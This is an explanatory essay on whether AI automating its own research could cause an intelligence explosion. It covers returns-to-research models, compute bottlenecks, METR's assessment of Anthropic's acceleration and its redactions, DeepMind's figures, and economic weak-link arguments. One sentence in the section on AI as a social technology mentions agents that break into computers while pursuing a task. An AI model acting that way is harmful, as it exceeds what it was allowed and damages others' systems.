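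Ramez Naam made a stronger objection in an essay on Stross's blog, where he argued that the difficulty of building a mind rises faster than the intelligence of its builders. If a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design, and the designers are only twice as good as before, then each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and r is 0.5. If Naam is right about the numbers, there will be no explosion. But he had no measurements for AI, and of the five fields above, only chess has a central estimate of r below 1.

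Naam also observed that a company like Intel is already a kind of superhuman intelligence, with thousands of engineers who use computers to design better computers, and it has not had an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions the same loop between chips and chip-design tools. But better chips do only part of the design work in that loop, and Intel can't copy its engineers onto each new generation of chips. Intel's history is good evidence that a partly automated loop can run for decades without runaway improvement, but weaker evidence about a fully automated one.

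Robin Hanson challenged the concept of intelligence in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He suspects that "intelligence" is a label for many unrelated qualities, as "better" is, and that a mind improves through many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, each of which somebody has to find. He illustrates this with an imaginary theory of betterness, which people could use to make everything better, including their ability to make things better, so that betterness would explode. Nobody believes this would happen, because "better" covers countless qualities that have little to do with each other.

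Hanson was partly right. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data, which comes from better filtering of text and large sums spent on new training material. This resembles Hanson's pile of separate improvements. But when companies trained language models with more computing power, the models became better at law, chemistry and programming together, which suggests that these abilities have something in common. An intelligence explosion could also still happen if AI became good at finding the separate improvements.

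Thorstad's point about performance is harder for believers to answer. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, computing power has grown exponentially while results have improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves like this, he argues, even steady exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. The games are a poor example, because their rating scale is logarithmic. A player 400 points ahead can expect to score about ten points to the opponent's one, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred to one, so a linear rise in the rating gap means an exponential rise in the ratio of expected scores. Weather forecasting is a better example. But the self-improvement loop depends on how much research AI can do, and a small improvement on a test could change that a lot or not at all.

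His two remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine tenths of a job becomes instant and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster. If 99% becomes instant, it is a hundred times faster, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise says that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. As for physical limits, the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. This limits hardware more than software, and Eth and Davidson see no reason why software should reach its limits just above the first AI that can replace human researchers. They agree, however, that r must eventually fall to zero. A runaway could therefore happen, last for a few years, and then stop.

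### Whether thinking can replace experiments

An AI company can copy an automated researcher a million times, but each copy will need chips for its experiments. AI research relies heavily on trial and error because nobody can reliably predict from theory alone whether a new training method will work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments. If progress depends on experiments, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

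Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this with a standard formula from economics. Write K for the computing power available for experiments and L for the amount of thinking. If the two count equally, research effort is

R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K times L.) The table starts with K and L both at 1 and increases only the thinking.

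| Increase in thinking | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. When σ is 2, thinking can replace experiments well enough for effort to keep growing. When σ is 1, more thinking always increases effort, but less than proportionally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this middle case for technology in general, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of American research spending. With physical inputs fixed, that weight multiplies λ, so an r of 1.2 falls to 0.84, which is too low for progress to accelerate. The original r would have to exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. AI research spends a far larger share of its budget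 on equipment. According to one estimate, researchers' pay makes up only a third of the cost of developing a model, and with a weight of one third, r would have to exceed 3.

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which this objection leaves out. If a company can train the same model with half the computing power, its chips can run twice as many experiments of that size. Thinking and experiments then both double, so research effort doubles too, whatever σ is. This removes the bottleneck as long as small experiments remain informative.

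The argument depends on that condition. Eth and Davidson think researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. They also expect automated researchers to waste fewer runs. A researcher with unlimited time to think could find every bug before starting an experiment, choose only the most promising experiments, and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear.

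But some improvements may show up only in the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others in which algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest, and the newest always use most of the chips, then efficiency gains will lead to bigger experiments rather than more of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that researchers may have found improvements for large models because they expected to build them, and would look for other kinds of improvement if their stock of chips were fixed.

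Nobody has settled the matter with data. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. The best test would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and see which teams achieve more. This would be expensive, so they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

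Training time is a related constraint, because a leading model can take months to train and can't do research until it is ready. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use part of each improvement to shorten the training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could build a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers what happens if the delay does not shrink. If each gain in research ability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the extra gain can't grow faster than 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the company adds. That would be extraordinary growth, but too slow for a takeoff within days.

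### More chips and the threshold in 2026

In practice the number of chips won't stay fixed, because better AI earns money, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technical one in a model where progress in each kind of research helps the others. In a simulation based on recent trends, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

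The result is useful because the two loops can together produce an explosion that neither would produce alone. So an r slightly below 1 for software, which would make progress fizzle out on fixed chips, does not rule out an explosion. But the simulation assumes from the start that software research is fully automated, and much of the disagreement is about whether that will happen. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, and a sceptic's whole case may be that it won't. Their six years therefore follow from a set of assumptions and are not a forecast.

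Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. For that, the product of three effects must be more than 1: the returns to research (r), the effect of software on AI's ability, and the effect of that ability on research effort. They estimate r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, and estimate the effect of software at 6.5. The last effect must therefore be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

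Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model gained 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% a point, compounded. The productivity gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold, and they think the staff probably overestimated it. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the loop was getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon.

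This is the most careful attempt so far to apply the theory to real companies, but its conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first ones. The value of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in which software efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that estimate, their formula gives an r of about 2.1, which lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% they observed. But r could also be lower. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now rising much faster than threefold a year and software is not keeping up, r is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty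 by publishing how fast their software improves and how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI.

Even crossing the threshold might not lead to a singularity, because AI may be better at improving some parts of a system than others. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Progress will then speed up briefly and stall unless AI can also improve the other parts. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely in the near term in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything.

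A real runaway might also be hard to notice. In Burtsev's model, it starts so gradually that it looks like ordinary progress. Watching a single company could mislead too, because companies learn from each other. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further progress there and 0.5 at the other. Neither could sustain a runaway alone, since 0.7 is less than 1, but together they produce 1.2 units for every one they started with, so the process grows.

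## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A runaway that starts gradually would be easy to miss, so it matters what AI companies can already measure inside their own laboratories. News about these measurements often conflates three claims: that AI writes much of a company's code, that AI speeds up the company's progress, and that each gain in speed leads to a larger one. Only the last would be an intelligence explosion. By December 2026 there was overwhelming evidence for the first claim and fairly good evidence for the second at one company, but nobody had shown the third.

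### Who does the work

By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September the company published a broader index of how much of its research Claude does. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude did at least large chunks of the work on more than 90% of this research. It led 26%, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously on any part that Anthropic measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the share Claude led had been close to zero in January, and that in August more than 30,000 agents were at work in the company at any one time.

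These figures show who does the work, but not how much faster it gets done. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that if everything other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the code output of people who used to spend half their time coding. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the rest of the job is not a strict bottleneck. But the extra code may be worth less than the old code. One reader replied to Kwa that a team that can produce code with less effort can test more product ideas without finding good ones much more often.

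### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has made the best attempt so far to measure the speed of progress itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

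The team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training had become, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about fifteen key employees. In its summary of this data, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

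METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taking its other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

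METR's estimate depends a good deal on which models it counts. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone who sees only the public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across all reasonable ways of doing the analysis, as Bot Mutiny reports. Progress probably did speed up, but "twice as fast" is a rounded guess from the middle of a wide range.

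METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. It adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If progress then was 20% below the normal pace, for example, progress 1.9 times as fast would be only about 1.5 times normal.

METR thinks that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this figure very uncertain and says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI helped mainly by assisting human researchers, and there were only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, though it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several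 times as more data came in.

### The redactions and the threshold

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the removals make METR's conclusions harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

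This is a sensible reason if the speed-up is dangerous, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. There is little sign that Anthropic was exaggerating, since METR considered the company's public estimate in August too low. Anthropic did have a motive, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and investors like fast progress.

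In its public risk report that month, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

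The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

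On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought after reading METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Both positions are compatible with the data, since the total acceleration is about twofold and the part that METR attributes to AI is somewhat less.

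Anthropic's statement matters as an admission about risk, but it adds no new measurement. The threshold also concerns only the speed of progress, so a company whose pace doubled once and then stayed the same for ten years would meet it without an intelligence explosion.

### More chips, staff and money

AI companies have also been buying chips and hiring people, which would speed up research even if their models didn't help. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. This growth explains much of the progress in both of the periods METR compared, but it could explain why progress was faster in the later period only if chips or staff grew faster then than before.

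METR is confident that the computing power used to *train* models did not do so. But companies also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave these too little weight. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can think of more experiments, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

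software progress is proportional to L^0.55 · K^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the computing power available for research. Suppose that AI doubles L and the company responds by doubling K. Progress doubles too, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and chips for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves about 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

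The objection is a good one, but it is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and much of the data that could settle it is confidential. What counts as AI's contribution is also debatable. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because its models had made them more useful, then in a sense AI caused the whole acceleration. But AI could not have done this with a fixed stock of chips, as a software-only explosion would require.

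In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This could reflect an accelerating feedback loop, since more revenue pays for more chips. But much of the acceleration may come from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because its revenue has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. For example, if one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second, 6.4-fold in the third and 8-fold in the fourth, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

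### What people think AI does for them

Employees report the largest gains. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI made researchers' labour four times as fast, overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast.

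People are also poor judges of their own speed. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers believed the tools were helping them, but *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data*, by ej88, reports that they took 20% longer when using them. The slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than the agents of late 2026, but the trial is still useful as evidence that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

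METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and the new recruits about 4% faster, with wide margins of error. But METR (2026) found that the trial no longer measured the speedup properly, because the developers who got the most out of AI were less willing to work without it. They declined to take part or withheld the tasks where AI helped most. The true gain could therefore be much larger, and METR decided to redesign the study.

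METR then surveyed technical workers, who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures are probably too high, though the upward trend is more believable. March 2025 falls within the first trial, when AI was slowing programmers down, although that trial studied a different group and measured speed rather than value. METR (2026) also notes that its own employees, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

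In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR added that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility that roughly matches what the assessment in the autumn found.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

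In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

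The next month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. AI could be supplying the extra effort that a laboratory needs to keep up its pace as ideas get harder to find. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though the rate of progress stayed the same.

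The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others use it only for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Kavukcuoglu's remark is plausible in the loose sense, but it would be false in the strict sense unless almost everything had changed in a few weeks.

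The two companies' automation figures don't show that Anthropic is ahead either. Google's 88% is the share of code changes that need a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic counts research that Claude leads while a person supervises, and some of that work would probably fall within Google's 88%. None of the research Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so it might even look less automated than Google by Google's definition.

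Their speeds may really differ, though. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on DeepMind's stalled models, missed deadlines and exhausted staff. It quoted an engineer who said that Google usually responds to such problems with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of computing power. These problems could cancel out a modest speed-up from AI. Recovering from them could also look like an acceleration, which is a reason to interpret the progress Kavukcuoglu described in November with caution.

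Anthropic has probably sped up more than DeepMind, but the gap is probably smaller than "twice as fast" and "no significant speed-up" imply. Each company uses its own index, and only Anthropic's result comes from an outside evaluator. METR could settle much of the question by scoring both companies' unreleased models on the same tests, if Google gave it the same access as Anthropic did.

### Testing for a self-sustaining loop

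AI can speed up research a good deal without causing runaway progress. Burtsev simulates a case in which the feedback from AI to research is always too weak to sustain itself. Even so, AGI arrives in about 21 years instead of 24, and superintelligence in 74 instead of 96. Runaway progress can also start slowly, so one can't tell from the speed of progress at any one time whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

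A better sign would be speed-ups that keep growing while staff and computing power stay the same. The table gives three invented examples, in points gained per year on an index of AI ability. On a scale like the Epoch index, the same gain each year already means exponential growth in efficiency.

| Period | One lasting speed-up | A speed-up that fades | A self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
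| First period with AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 16 | 28 |
| Third | 20 | 13 | 39 |

METR's comparison of the years before and after October 2025 covers only the first two rows, where all three columns are the same.

Companies won't stop buying chips to run an experiment, but researchers can correct for some of the growth in computing power. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. Suppose a company's best model gains 20 points in a year when training compute grows fourfold, and 30 points the next year, when it grows sixteenfold. The total gain is 50% larger in the second year, but compute accounts for 9 points in the first year and 18 in the second, so the gain from better software rises only from 11 to 12. Even that small rise might come from extra staff or experiments.

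A direct experiment would be more convincing. A company could give a team a fixed number of people and chips and ask it to keep halving the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. After each halving, the team would train a better assistant on its own chips, using only its own improvements, before starting on the next halving. If the halvings took twelve weeks, then ten, then eight, the loop would be sustaining itself, at least for a while. The team would have to find a new improvement each time, because repeating an old one would show that the assistants were getting better but wouldn't account for ideas getting harder to find. It would also have to use the improved assistants in real work, because, as Burtsev notes, some of what AI contributes fails an evaluation or is never reviewed for lack of time, and so doesn't reach the next model.

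This would take time as well as money. Burtsev assumes that an improvement in AI takes about six months to feed back into research. At that pace, three more rounds would last until mid-2028. If the loop is self-sustaining, the rounds should get shorter and the answer should come sooner.

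## How fast capable AI changes work and the economy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if AI becomes able to carry on AI research by itself. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. That same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. The two groups have continued to debate each other since then.

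### From the model to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity is one, and they expect it to change most people's work. They argue that a powerful technology affects society through a chain of steps, each with its own speed limit, and that the slowest steps depend on people and organisations. Narayanan used programming to illustrate this chain in a keynote to AI researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

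| Step | Example from programming | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Models get better at writing code | Shortages of chips, and researchers who all pursue the same ideas |
| Products | Companies turn the models into coding agents | Making the product reliable enough for real jobs |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which work to give an agent | Habits, and the time it takes to learn the risks |
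| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Changes to organisations, training and law |

Good test results do not guarantee a good product. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its successes were cases that doctors had spotted first. Narayanan's team measured the reliability of models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

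Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades mainly on the history of electricity. Early factories had one big steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power saved very little. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first power station, once firms had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

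Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people don't change how they work just because a product is available, but AI may change work faster than electricity did, which took forty years. A factory owner had to put up a new building to make good use of electricity, whereas an office can get a new AI model overnight on the computers it already has. AI can also help to plan the reorganisation.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because it predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities grow quickly. This argument is consistent, and it means that one of Narayanan's own mistakes doesn't count against the thesis. He said in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, a few months before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture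 with a completely new construction. But the argument also means that only evidence from workplaces can show whether the thesis is right.

### Whether AI can remove the limits itself

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may hold meetings for months before it buys a sepsis tool, but much of the use of AI by doctors and legal professionals began without any institution deciding on it. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

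These figures show that early adoption can be very fast, but they are weak evidence about adaptation. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may give better care but still sees the same number of patients in the same building. Both groups could therefore be right about different steps in the chain.

The AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that only AI companies need to adopt AI for an intelligence explosion to happen. Governments and armed forces are the other important users in its scenario. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can adopt each one almost at once. Anthropic's use of Claude to write most of its code supports this. Once the companies have superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

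The two groups also disagree about how much real-world practice AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that AI needs more practice because it learns less from each example, and that better AI could learn more.

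Narayanan answers that some limits lie outside the AI. Testing a medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and a better model design does not make patients' bodies respond sooner. This is a good reason to expect a delay, but the eventual effect could still be large. If a drug takes five years in the laboratory and ten in trials, instant laboratory work would bring it to patients in ten years instead of fifteen. But if AI designed a hundred good drugs at once, and hospitals found enough volunteers, all hundred could go through trials at the same time and reach patients after the same ten years.

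In November 2025, members of the two groups published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should watch for one. This narrows the dispute a good deal. Narayanan sets a similar condition in his keynote, where he defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

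### Strange without being a singularity

The political scientist Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, the statistician who dated the singularity to the industrial revolution, think this debate leaves out much of what matters. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they compare language models to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, a government form reduces a person's life to a few boxes, and a language model condenses an enormous amount of text into something people can ask questions of. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues had already argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that such models are mainly a way for people to use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents.

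Condensing information always loses some of it, and the loss affects some people more than others. Farrell and Shalizi explain that training a model to do well on average makes it better at common cases but worse at rare ones. A benefits office that used such a model might handle typical claims quickly and unusual ones badly, with no warning that it was doing so. Average productivity would rise, but people with unusual claims would be worse off.

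In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell drops Shalizi's claim that the singularity ended in 1918 and describes a "Slow Singularity" that has been going on for more than two centuries, with AI as its latest stage. He thinks powerful technologies spread slowly because using them well means changing society, and people fight over which changes to make and who will benefit. His emphasis on conflict adds to Narayanan and Kapoor's account, where the delays sound more like problems of habit and management.

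The social view gives no dates or growth rates, so it is harder to test than the other two. It also doesn't easily account for agents that pursue a task for hours and break into computers along the way, since markets and libraries don't do this. But it explains how AI could change society profoundly before the effects appear in economic statistics.

### Why the slowest task matters most

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.8 hours, but the rest still takes 20, so the whole job takes 20.8 hours and is only 4.8 times faster. Speeding up the AI further hardly helps until it can also do the remaining tasks.

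| Share of the job AI does | Speed of the whole job if AI is 100 times faster | If AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of software work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, installing and maintaining it, and being accountable for the result. He thinks these other parts may be growing. If AI made coding and debugging instant and changed nothing else, the whole job would go about 1.5 times faster. That limit is not permanent, since agents can also run tests and draft plans, and each task they take over raises it.

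Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. He calls the tasks that slow down the rest "weak links".

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

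(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. They use a value of 0.3 in most of their work, which makes substitution difficult.

| Tasks automated | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

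The value of σ matters enormously once AI can do most tasks. Jones's main evidence for a low value is that information technology still accounts for only a few percent of national income, even though computers are everywhere. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, its share should have grown much larger.

The formula also assumes that people whose work is automated contribute nothing elsewhere. In the middle row, half of all paid work disappears and output rises by 19%. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and raised output there by half, total output would rise by nearly 80%. The small figures in the table are therefore too low for an economy that has time to adjust.

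### When the limit gives way

Tasks that hold the economy back stop doing so once machines can do them too. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks already automated. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated, but it is still at least 57% if they assume that tasks are even harder to substitute for one another.

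They then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, although the model would break down before then.

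Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, but if 5% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the simulation based on American business as a whole, GDP looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years.

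Some weak links may last because customers like having a person do the work, even if a machine could do it well. Tim O'Reilly cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects people to spend more on services with a human element as they get richer. Starbucks, for example, is reversing some of its automation and hiring more baristas.

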